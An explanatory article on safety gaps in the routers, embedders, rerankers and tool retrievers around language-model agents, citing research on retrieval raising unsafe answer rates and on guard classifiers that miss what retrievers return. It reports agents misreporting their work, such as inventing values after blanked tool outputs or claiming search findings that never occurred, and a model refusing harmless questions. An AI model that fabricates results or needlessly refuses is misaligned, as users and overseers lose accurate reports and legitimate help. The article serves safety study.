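# Oversight of the retrievers, rerankers, indexes and routers in AI agent systems

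## What, besides the language model, makes decisions in an agent pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database lookup or a payment system and reading the results until it finishes a task. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. In most products, other programs choose the documents, memories and tools that go into the context, and sometimes another program chooses which of several language models will handle the request. Safety training and most safety tests concern the language model, so a fault in one of the other programs can change what a product does while the model still passes every test.

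A product that combines language models with other components is a composite system. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write it as a function f(L, C, D): the language models L, the other components C, and the design D that connects them. Some components, such as a calculator, only carry out the model's instructions. Selection components make decisions, which they output as scores or choices rather than prose. A retriever picks candidate passages, memories or tools for a query. An embedding index stores a collection in a form that makes retrieval fast. A reranker rescores the candidates and keeps the best few, and a router decides which model or server handles a request. Using retrieved passages to help answer a query is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

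Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a pair of headphones stopped working after six weeks. The shop's agent has to decide whether the customer can have a refund. The shop's rules allow refunds only within 30 days, except for defective goods, so the customer should get one.

| Component | Receives | Passes on | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The customer's message | The name of one model | Every other model in the pool |
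| Embedder | A short search query | A list of about 1,000 numbers | The wording |
| Index | That list | 100 of 50,000 passages | 49,900 passages |
| Reranker | The query and 100 passages | 5 passages | 95 passages |
| Tool retriever | A search for tools | 3 of 200 tools | 197 tools |
| Language model | The conversation, 5 passages, 3 tools | An answer or a tool call | Passages and tools it does not use |

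The numbers in the example are invented but typical. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) reports that Fin, the customer-support agent of the software company Intercom, fetches 40 passages and keeps perhaps 5 to 10.

### Picking the model

Routers exist mainly to save money, since an easy question does not need the most expensive model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts them into six kinds. Difficulty-aware routers estimate how hard a query is, from its length and vocabulary or with a trained classifier. Preference-aligned routers learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. One such router, RouteLLM, estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. Clustering routers group past queries by similarity, measure every model on every group, and send each new query to the model with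 the best price-adjusted record in the nearest group. Reinforcement-learning routers adjust their choices based on rewards, some of them during live use. Uncertainty-based routers generally act only after a model has answered, by checking how confident it was. Cascades send a query to a small model first, then to a larger one if the answer's quality score is too low.

Many routers choose the model with the highest value of predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost, where λ sets how much a unit of cost matters. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula. Suppose the small model has an 80% chance of answering the refund question correctly at 0.1 cents, and the large one has a 90% chance at 2 cents. If λ is 0.1 for each cent of cost, the router chooses the small model, which scores 0.79 to the large model's 0.70. If λ is 0.02, it chooses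 the large model, which scores 0.86 to the small model's 0.80 or so. The formula has no term for how much damage a wrong answer would do, and it accounts for difficulty only indirectly. Wang and colleagues found that the choices of six commercial routers tracked difficulty weakly at best.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mass audience with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go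 plan (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*).

A router's decisions are unusually hard to inspect because the models it doesn't choose usually produce no answer to compare. An operator can see in the shop's log that the small model handled the refund question, but would have to run the request again to find out what the large model would have answered. Moslem and Kelleher treat this as a problem for training too, since past traffic contains only one model's answer to each query. Cascades are an exception, because the small model's rejected draft exists and an operator could keep it.

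None of this concerns the "routing" inside a mixture-of-experts model, where a gating network sends each token to a few blocks within a layer, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes. *ScoutRoute* (2026) stresses that developers train the gate and blocks together, whereas a router between models chooses among models trained independently.

### Turning the question into numbers

Older RAG systems searched once, using the user's question as the query. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which the language model decides when to search, writes the query, and may search again after reading the results. Fin also starts by condensing the conversation into a short query. Information can therefore be lost before any retriever runs. If the query for the headphones becomes "refund after six weeks", for example, it omits the defect that the answer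 depends on.

The embedder then converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, made so that related texts get nearby lists. The embedders released with *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produce between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on model size. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles, and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

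Suppose the query is represented by the vector (2, 1, 2), a passage on returns by (1, 2, 2), and a passage on gift wrapping by (−2, 2, 1). Each vector has a length of 3, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 9. The similarity between the query and the returns passage is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.89. For the gift-wrapping passage it is (−4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0, so the returns passage ranks first. The ranking depends only on the angles between the vectors, and the individual numbers need not mean anything to a human reader.

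Contrastive training sets the angles between the embedder's vectors. Developers give the embedder a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that do not (the negatives), then adjust the model to raise the query's similarity to the positive and lower its similarity to the negatives. For Fin, Intercom mined about two million real queries. Each training example had one high-scoring passage that Fin had used in its answer and four that the search had returned but Fin had not used. To calculate the training loss, developers scale and exponentiate each similarity, then take the negative logarithm of the positive's share of the total. The choice of negatives matters a great deal because, as Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, an embedder learns to separate only what its training forces it to separate. With random negatives,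 it learns to distinguish passages about refunds from recipes, but not one refund rule from another.

The embedding does not preserve the query's wording, and it loses some of the detail because a single list of numbers cannot hold it all. Intercom discards the query's embedding immediately after the search, for privacy. An investigator with the query's text and the same version of the embedder could recompute it later.

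### Finding the nearest passages

Before the customer wrote, the shop had cut its documents into passages and embedded each one. Intercom holds embeddings for more than 300 million passages. Choosing where to cut is a decision, and Shah and colleagues warn that cutting at fixed lengths can break up sentences and paragraphs. In the refund case, the 30-day limit could land in one passage and the exception for defective goods in the next. The system would then rank the two separately when choosing which passages to retrieve.

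Exact nearest-neighbour search compares the query with all 50,000 passages and returns the true top 100. In general, the k highest-scoring items are called the top-k, and only they go on to the next stage. Approximate search saves time by skipping most of the comparisons. One common method links each passage to some of its neighbours in a graph and follows the links towards the query. Elastic, a maker of search software, notes that this method can miss a neighbour if it stops too early. Recall is the share of the true nearest items that the search returns. At a recall of 0.95, the search misses five of the true top 100 passages and returns five more distant ones instead. Even perfect recall means only that the search found the nearest lists of numbers, which may or may not belong to useful passages.

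The documentation for two database products, Google Cloud's *Choose a vector index in AlloyDB AI* and pgvector's *Indexing*, describes exact search as the default and approximate search as an option for speed. *Indexing* also warns that, unlike an ordinary database index, an approximate index changes the results of a query.

Nobody normally looks at the 49,900 passages left out. The 100 that are returned come in the same form whether or not they include the exception for defective goods. Even a company that studies its search logs closely may not find out what its search missed. Intercom trained its new retriever on examples drawn only from the 40 passages that its existing search had returned for each query, so a passage that search had missed could not serve as a positive or negative example for that query.

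### Scoring query and passage together

An embedder turns the query and the passage into separate lists of numbers, and only those lists are compared. A typical reranker joins the query and passage into one text and runs a model over it, so every word of the query can affect how the model processes every word of the passage. Shah and colleagues credit this design, called a cross-encoder, with capturing negation and exact matches that a single list of numbers tends to lose. For example, "we refund opened headphones" and "we do not refund opened headphones" share a topic but state opposite policies.

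Joint scoring takes much more computation than separate scoring. With separate scoring, the shop embeds its 50,000 passages once, in advance, and each new question takes one run of the embedder plus some fast arithmetic. A joint score depends on both the question and the passage, so it can't be computed in advance, and scoring every passage would take 50,000 runs per question. The pipeline therefore has the index select 100 candidates and the reranker score only those, which takes 100 runs. The reranker can reorder the candidates, but it cannot retrieve a passage the index left out.

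Developers train rerankers either on passages labelled relevant or irrelevant, or by distillation, in which the reranker learns to reproduce a stronger model's judgments. *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares the two methods. Fin's reranker was trained by distillation, as *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) describes. A language model ranked 40 passages by relevance for each of 400,000 real queries, which gave 16 million query-passage pairs. The training penalised the reranker whenever it scored a passage above one that the language model had ranked higher.

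The 95 rejected passages are easier to inspect than anything the index leaves out, because each has a score. Intercom kept such scores from an earlier reranking experiment and used them to train the retriever. Its main measure of success for both components was the resolution rate, the share of conversations that Fin closes without a human. That is a reasonable goal for a support company, but a customer who accepts a mistaken refusal and leaves may well count as resolved.

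### Offering the tools

The agent now has five passages and needs tools to act. Each tool's written description takes up room in the language model's context. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an example set of 58 tools from five services takes about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Models also choose less accurately from long lists. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that a model shown every tool picked the right one 92.4% of the time when there were 15 tools and 78.2% when there were 640.

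A tool retriever shortens the list of tools given to the language model. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) distinguishes retrievers that compare embeddings, classifiers that predict the relevant tools from a fixed set, and models with a special token for each tool in their vocabulary. Keyword search also works. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the language model writes a query or a text pattern, a program matches it against the names and descriptions of up to 10,000 tools and their arguments, and the model receives five tools by default. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from 79.5% to 88.1%.

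The shortlist limits what the agent can do for the customer. If the three tools are "look up order", "send return label" and "issue store credit", the agent cannot refund the money, even if the model has the exception for defective goods in its context and applies it correctly. It can search again if something in its context suggests that a better tool exists. Anthropic's response includes the search and the tools it found, so a shop that saves its responses can check which tools the model had to choose from. The service stores nothing afterwards, and the response does not list the tools that the search left out.

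The model then writes its answer, which is the part that people and safety filters examine. Fin's engine, for example, has a validation layer that checks responses against safety and correctness standards. A polite refusal that cites the 30-day rule contains nothing harmful and agrees with every passage the model received.

### What "non-language-model" means here

"Besides the language model" describes a component's role in the system, since the component itself is often built from a language model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built both their embedders and their rerankers from Qwen3 language models, though neither component writes sentences. The embedder uses the model's internal state at the end of a text as the list of numbers representing that text. The reranker puts the query and a passage into a prompt and scores the passage by how likely the model is to continue with "yes"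 rather than "no".

Different kinds of systems can also fill the same role. Intercom bought a commercial reranker from Cohere, then replaced it with its own model based on ModernBERT, a network that encodes text but cannot write it. Fin's engineers also deployed a prompted language model as a reranker, after work to make it five times faster. In tool search, a keyword formula with no neural network can fill the same role. An inventory that lists only a product's "AI models" could miss the formula, though it affects the outcome just as much.

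Some routers are themselves language models, so it is more useful to classify a component by what it passes on than by whether it is a language model. Router-R1, in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, is a language model that reasons in text before it names the model to call. Another router, xRouter, may answer the question itself, in which case it is not acting as a selection component for that request.

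The firmer difference is in training. Developers train chat models, among other things, to refuse harmful requests, whereas the objectives described above reward similarity to a relevant passage, agreement with a relevance ranking, or accuracy relative to cost. Designers can add safety checks on queries and answers, as in some cascades that Moslem and Kelleher mention, but a relevance score does not include such checks. If a query asks how to defraud the refund desk, a well-trained embedder gives its highest scores to the passages that explain how, because its developers trained it only to match passages to queries.

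## Why does testing and training the model leave these components uncovered?

Whether an agent does harm depends on which contexts its language model receives and on how the model behaves in each of them. With c standing for a context, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c)

where the sum runs over every context the model could receive. The values of P(c) make up the context mix, meaning how often each context occurs in use. P(harm | c) is the model's harm rate in context c. Users' requests and the model's own search queries influence the context mix, but the selection components determine which passages and tools come back. In a product with a router, the harm rate also depends on which model the router picked.

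The formula is the law of total probability, so the argument doesn't rest on any disputed assumption. The formula shows what a safety test estimates. Testers give the model a set of contexts and count the harmful results, which gives them the average harm rate over those contexts. That average is a reliable guide to the product only if the testers' contexts occur in about the same proportions as the product's, or if the model behaves about equally well in all of them.

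Changing the embedder can make an agent more harmful even if the model stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the online shop's agent gives customers harmful advice in 0.1% of ordinary contexts and in 30% of contexts that contain an outdated version of the shop's safety instructions. If outdated instructions turn up in 0.1% of contexts, the overall rate of harmful advice is 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 30%, or about 0.13%. Then the shop installs a new embedder that ranks the old instructions higher, and they turn up in 5% of contexts. The overall rate is now 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 1.6%, which is about twelve times as high.

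The shop would probably not have foreseen the problem by testing the model. If testers had drawn 1,000 contexts at random from the original traffic, there would have been a 37% chance that none contained the old instructions. Further training on ordinary contexts would not help much either, because halving their harm rate would lower the new total only from 1.60% to 1.55%. Training the model to distrust outdated instructions could help a lot. If it cut the harm rate in contexts with those instructions from 30% to 3%, the total would fall to about 0.25%. But the developers would have to know that these contexts had become common.

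Some definitions of safety depend on the mix of contexts an agent receives. Franco and Gershenson (2026) propose several definitions in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Under one of them, an agent is safe if, for inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, the chance of a dangerous request within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. An agent that is safe for one distribution can therefore be unsafe for another.

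### The same models with and without documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) kept the models fixed and changed the contexts. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, retrieved with BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier, which is a separate model that flags harmful content in requests or answers.

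Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often when they had documents. Llama-3-8B, one of the safer models, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only a small part of this. An and colleagues used two models to classify the retrieved paragraphs, and only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time when given one of those sets and 7.9% of the time when given a safe set. Weighting these rates by how often each kind of set occurred gives 0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9%, or about 1.7% + 7.5%, which adds up to the 9.2%. Roughly four fifths of the unsafe answers therefore followed safe documents, and a perfect filter on the documents would have left the rate near 8%.

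An and colleagues looked through a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a document on how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse. An and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that developers do most safety training on questions without documents, and that this training carries over poorly to requests to answer from sources because they look too different.

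They also optimised adversarial prompts to make a model comply with harmful requests. Prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed when documents were added. Prompts optimised against a fixed set of documents also lost some of their effect in the full system, because changing the prompt changed what the retriever returned. So testing the model alone can miss weaknesses in the full system and find others that the full system mostly lacks.

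The models in this experiment are now old, and a keyword retriever may return different passages from an embedding-based one. The one apparent exception, Gemma-7B, is misleading because it looked about as safe with documents as without while often failing at the task. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, and from the outside such failures look the same as caution.

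### Changing one kind of document at a time

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated effects that the earlier experiment had mixed together. They used a language model to help write 346 harmful questions, each with an answer in a Wikipedia article. They then tested five open models on every question under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They placed the documents in the context themselves, without using a retriever.

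The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

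Three guard classifiers voted separately on whether answers were harmful, which is not quite the same as whether they were correct. Harm rates were lower than the rates of correct answers, partly because the classifiers did not flag answers that the model had labelled as educational. The ordering was similar, however, with harm highest for every model when a document contained the answer and lowest with random documents.

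The on-topic condition bears on An and colleagues' most surprising claim, that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe. In this condition, Qwen's harm rate was clearly higher than without documents and Phi's was slightly higher, while the other three models stayed near their baseline or fell below it. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from its own training. The two experiments used different models, questions and documents, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The claim now looks true of some models rather than of models in general.

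The low figures for random documents rule out the simple explanation that any long context weakens a model's safety training. They are weaker evidence that the models themselves are safe, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents, and many refusals were on the grounds that the documents did not contain the answer. A model that refuses for that reason might well comply once a better search finds the right page.

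In both experiments, the harm rate varied a great deal with the contents of the context. Llama-3.1-8B answered between 0.3% and 41.3% of the same questions correctly, depending only on the documents supplied with them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the retriever because a poor one could make a model look safe by failing to find the harmful page. That design is right for measuring the model, but it means the benchmark cannot show which of the tested conditions a given product matches.

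### What retrievers find when the query is harmful

Testing the model doesn't measure how often a retriever passes a harmful passage to it. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured this for six retrievers in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They took 520 malicious queries, had a language model without safety training write one matching passage for each, and mixed these passages into a collection from Wikipedia. Then they checked whether each retriever ranked the matching passage first.

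Four of the six retrievers put the matching harmful passage first for more than half of the queries. LLM2Vec had the highest rate, at 61%. The two below half were Promptriever, at 49%, and DPR, an older design, at 16%. If any harmful passage counts, not just the matching one, five of the retrievers put one first for over 90% of the queries.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had been through safety training, but that training did little to stop them from retrieving harmful passages. Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse by having it produce refusals, which an embedder cannot output. Promptriever also follows detailed instructions about what to find. When BehnamGhader and colleagues added ten variants of the harmful passage for each of 50 topics and described one variant in the query, Promptriever ranked that variant about second on average.

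The researchers then gave the retrieved passages to language models. When Llama3-8B-Instruct had ten of these passages in its context, a guard classifier flagged its answers as harmful for 67% of the queries. This is close to a worst case, because the collection held a purpose-written passage for every malicious query, which few companies' documents would, and retrievers may also favour text written by language models.

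Combining these retrieval rates with the *RAG-Safety-Bench* figures gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of retriever matters. The estimate assumes that a product passes one document to Llama-3.1-8B, and that the document either contains the harmful answer or is merely on topic. If the retriever finds the answer 16% of the time, like DPR, the model would answer about 10% of harmful questions correctly (0.16 × 41.3% + 0.84 × 4.3%). If it finds the answer 61% of the time, like LLM2Vec, the model would answer about 27% correctly. The two experiments used different questions and passages, so neither number predicts the rate in a real product. But an engineer who compared the two retrievers on ordinary questions would see only an improvement, because LLM2Vec beat DPR on both of the harmless question sets that BehnamGhader and colleagues tried (51% to 45% and 67% to 53%). In general, the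 retrievers that did better on harmless questions also did better on malicious ones.

### Can a careful model make up for bad contexts?

If a model's harm rate were below 0.1% in every possible context, the product's rate would also be below 0.1%, whatever the retriever returned, because the product's rate is an average over those contexts. This is the best argument for concentrating on the model, and some evidence supports it. In An and colleagues' experiment, Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents and 0.7% with safe documents. The models' safety ranking also stayed mostly the same when documents were added, so choosing a safer model helps. Newer models may do better still.

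But even Claude-3.5-Sonnet answered unsafely 6.8% of the time when the retrieved documents contained a harmful answer, about ten times its rate with safe documents. Its overall rate was only about 1%, partly because Wikipedia rarely supplied such harmful documents, and would have been different with another collection.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared Gemma models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The larger models were generally safer, but models of every size became less safe when they worked as agents with access to retrieval.

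*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models from five families on 320 harmful requests, using 1,405 real web pages rated from strongly opposed to the harmful act to openly instructional. On average, even pages that opposed the act raised harmful compliance by 25% compared with no page. The harmful content came from the model's own knowledge, and the page seems mainly to have made the model more likely to respond. This fits Qwen's behaviour better than that of the models that stayed near their baseline in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

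The way a page reached the model also affected how far the model complied with harmful requests. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool and answered in the same turn, 2.47 when the page was pasted into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards. These differences are modest, but they come from the design of the pipeline, since the model and the page were the same each time.

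Showing that a model is careful in every context is also hard. Franco and Gershenson proved that a verifier that can only run an agent, without looking inside it, must examine at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 contexts to be right about every possible agent. L is the number of entries the context can hold, and B + 1 is the number of values each entry can take. With just 20 entries and two possible values, that is 1,048,595 contexts, and a real context can hold many thousands of tokens. The proof uses agents constructed to hide a single dangerous context, and real models may be much more regular. Testers who assume some regularity can get useful estimates from far fewer contexts. But those estimates apply to the kinds of context they sampled, so testers still need to know the mix of contexts the model will receive.

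Finally, some failures have little to do with how careful the model is. If the shop's search returns the 30-day refund rule without the exception for defective goods, even a careful model will apply the rule and refuse the customer with the broken headphones. This is an unreported miss, in which a search returns passages as usual but none contains the needed information. More safety training does not add the exception to the model's context. The model might suspect a gap and search again, but that is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. The model's care also has no effect on requests that the router sends elsewhere.

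### Why a guard classifier does not close the gap

Many products add guard classifiers before the model, after it, or both. A guard before the model reads the words of the query, whereas an embedding-based retriever uses only the query's embedding. Developers train the two separately, on different data and for different purposes, and neither is trained to agree with the other. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that a guard classifier and a retriever can disagree about the same query, so a guard's approval does not show that the search results will be harmless.

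A guard could check the retrieved passages instead, but most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed passages that two judges had rated safe. The remaining option is to check the final answer, but guards often disagree about whether an answer is safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the answers to questions about fraud and scams, while ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. The benchmark therefore used a majority vote of three guards, which few products are likely to do for every answer. Nawal and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed elevated when they filtered both requests and answers with Llama Guard. They also tried a defence that checked the request and the retrieved page together, but its verdicts depended more on the request than on the page.

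Guards catch some harmful answers and probably make a product safer, but they check for harmful content, so they would miss the shop's mistaken refusal, which contains none.

### Safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

A product may fail even if every component passes its own tests. Computer security researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s, while working on systems that handle both secret and public information. They wanted these systems to have noninterference, meaning that nothing users with secret access do can affect what other users see. McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) is the classic paper on whether such properties survive when systems are joined. It showed that two systems can each have noninterference while the system made by connecting them does not, and it proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, as a replacement.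 *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that this result mattered in practice because different teams build different components and would like to verify each one separately.

The same work describes a small program by Wittbold and Johnson that shows how a component can pass a reasonable test and still leak. The program picks a random bit and shows it to a secret user, who replies with a bit. It then outputs 1 to a public user if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Since the public user never sees the random bit, they can't work out the secret user's reply from the output alone, so the program passes a test called nondeducibility on inputs. But the secret user sees the random bit before replying, and can use it to send the public user any message. They reply with the opposite bit to send a 1 and the same bit to send a 0.

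The leak depends on feedback, because the secret user's reply depends on what the program has just shown. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and they gave a way of connecting systems with feedback that also preserves it. An agent has this kind of feedback, because the passages from one search influence the next query, whereas a pipeline that searches once and then answers does not. The comparison is only an analogy, since noninterference concerns the flow of secrets, not refunds or dangerous advice. Removing feedback is not enough to prevent harm in the ordinary sense, since An and colleagues' pipeline searched only once and still produced unsafe answers from a safe model and safe documents.

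Franco and Gershenson give a proof that applies directly to agents. It uses two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 only sends the number 1, and sender 2 only sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1 and otherwise stops, and receiver 2 does the same for a 2. All four are safe alone. Each sender is also safe with the receiver of the other number, but unsafe with the receiver of the same number.

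Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. No such list can exist, because the two safe pairs would put all four agents on it, and it would then also approve the two unsafe pairs. The receivers were never safe, and testing them with every possible message would have shown this, but that again means testing every context. A regulator who banned both receivers would also lose the safe pairs.

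Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece with no new measurements, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) conclude more generally that safety belongs to the whole deployed system rather than to the model alone.

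Training runs into a similar difficulty. The usual way to align a model with people's preferences is to show them two outputs, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* that people see only the final output of a composite system, and their preferences about it do not split into separate preferences for each component. In their example, a user asks for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 writes three captions that describe increasing anger, and the image generator DALL-E draws each caption accurately, but in one attempt the pictures still show no clear progression. Neither component has made an obvious mistake, so it's unclear which one a developer should correct. With a smaller language model and a different image generator, only 32% of results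 on similar tasks were correct.

The same applies to the shop's retriever. A passage that states the exception for defective goods in dense legal language might be enough for a large model but useless to a small one. Whether the retriever chose well then depends on which model the router picked, so it can't be judged from a label on the passage alone. Training also faces a technical obstacle because components often exchange plain text, and the standard method, which uses calculus to trace an error back through a network, can't trace it through text.

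Wang and colleagues got around this by recording what the components passed to each other and training them together on preferences about the final result, which raised the success rate. They tested the method on a language model paired with an image generator and on pairs of language models, but not on a retriever, reranker or router.

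## Can an agent tell when its search has missed the answer?

When the online shop's agent looks up the refund rules, the search tool returns the five highest-scoring passages, however low their scores are, and the model never receives the rest. The tool returns five passages whether or not the exception for defective goods is among them, and would do so even if nothing in the index were about refunds.

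An agent would probably notice that the recipes are irrelevant. The 30-day rule is harder to doubt, because it is on topic and seems to answer the question.

Models are much less likely to answer dishonestly when a tool reports its own failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool's response carried an error status, none of the model's answers was dishonest under a typical business prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% were dishonest, meaning the model stated a value anyway or blamed a restriction that did not exist. A program can detect and report a timeout, but a search that finds nothing useful has still run as designed, so there is no error to report.

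Commercial data services have a similar problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one service for people at the level "vp" and got 28,417 records. The same search for "vice_president" returned zero records and no error, because the service does not use that term. Across twelve models, agents noticed such failures in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. All four authors have ties to Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach these services, but they have released a record of every call.

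### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when a search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They indexed 21 million Wikipedia passages with BM25 and took 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles. They ran each question twice, once with the full index and once with the answer removed. To remove it, the search tool filtered out every passage from the articles that held the answer, and any other passage that mentioned it, then filled the list with the next best passages. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that agents saw in the filtered runs and found no answer in any of them, so an agent that still answered correctly must have known the answer from training.

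In place of passages, the tool could return one of five messages:

- a bare code meaning "no result"
- an empty list
- the code with an explanation, beginning "No reliable results were found for this query"
- the explanation plus a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown"
- the usual passages under a warning that they might be irrelevant

In the main test, the researchers told the tool which questions had holes, so it refused on exactly those. This separated the agents' reactions from the tool's ability to detect a miss. The table compares results from the ordinary tool and the explained refusal on questions with holes, averaged over the two question sets.

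| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, refusal | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

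The remaining runs ended with a correct answer from memory or with no answer. The wrong-answer rates are upper bounds, because the scoring matched text strings and missed some correct answers.

With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from one of the irrelevant passages. The two Qwen3 models almost always stopped copying when the tool refused. Haiku 4.5 abstained about half the time, and the suggestion to answer "unknown" raised its rate from 57% to 81%. The warning above the usual passages raised the three agents' average abstention rate only from 24% to 29%, compared with 84% for the explained refusal. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence raised it only to 32%.

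Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the refusal. They were right on 39% of the questions with holes and wrong on 43%. The system prompt worked better for them than the refusal, but it raised abstention to only 17%. Chandradevan and colleagues count abstention as the desired result, which is debatable when a model can answer correctly from memory. A user asking about history may well prefer that answer. But a model has no memory of a particular shop's refund rules, so any answer it gives is a guess based on what shops usually do.

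Developers trained Search-R1, a small model, to search by rewarding exact correct answers, so answering "unknown" never earned a reward. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs where that answer was wrong, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four refusals in a row.

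This test uses unusually clear cases of a missing answer. Only 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions items met its conditions, one of which was that no other passage near the top of the results contained the answer. Real collections also contain outdated and partial answers, which agents may handle differently.

### The price of detecting a miss

In a real product, nobody can tell the tool when a search has missed the answer, so it has to estimate this from the search results. Any such detector will let some misses through and refuse some questions that the tool could have answered from the index. Lowering the threshold for refusal reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

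Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. The simplest was a statistical model that used 14 properties of the list of search scores, such as the gap between the best score and the rest. Another used a reranker and refused if even the best passage scored too low. They set the thresholds on separate questions, aiming for false refusals on at most 5% of answerable questions, or 10% in a looser version. The strictest detector had no such limit. It used a language model to remove every passage that could not support an answer, and the tool refused if none remained. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions before the slash and HotpotQA after it.

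| Detector | Holes refused | Answerable questions refused | Abstention on holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 15 / 12% |
| Score statistics | 16 / 37% | 5 / 7% | 26 / 26% |
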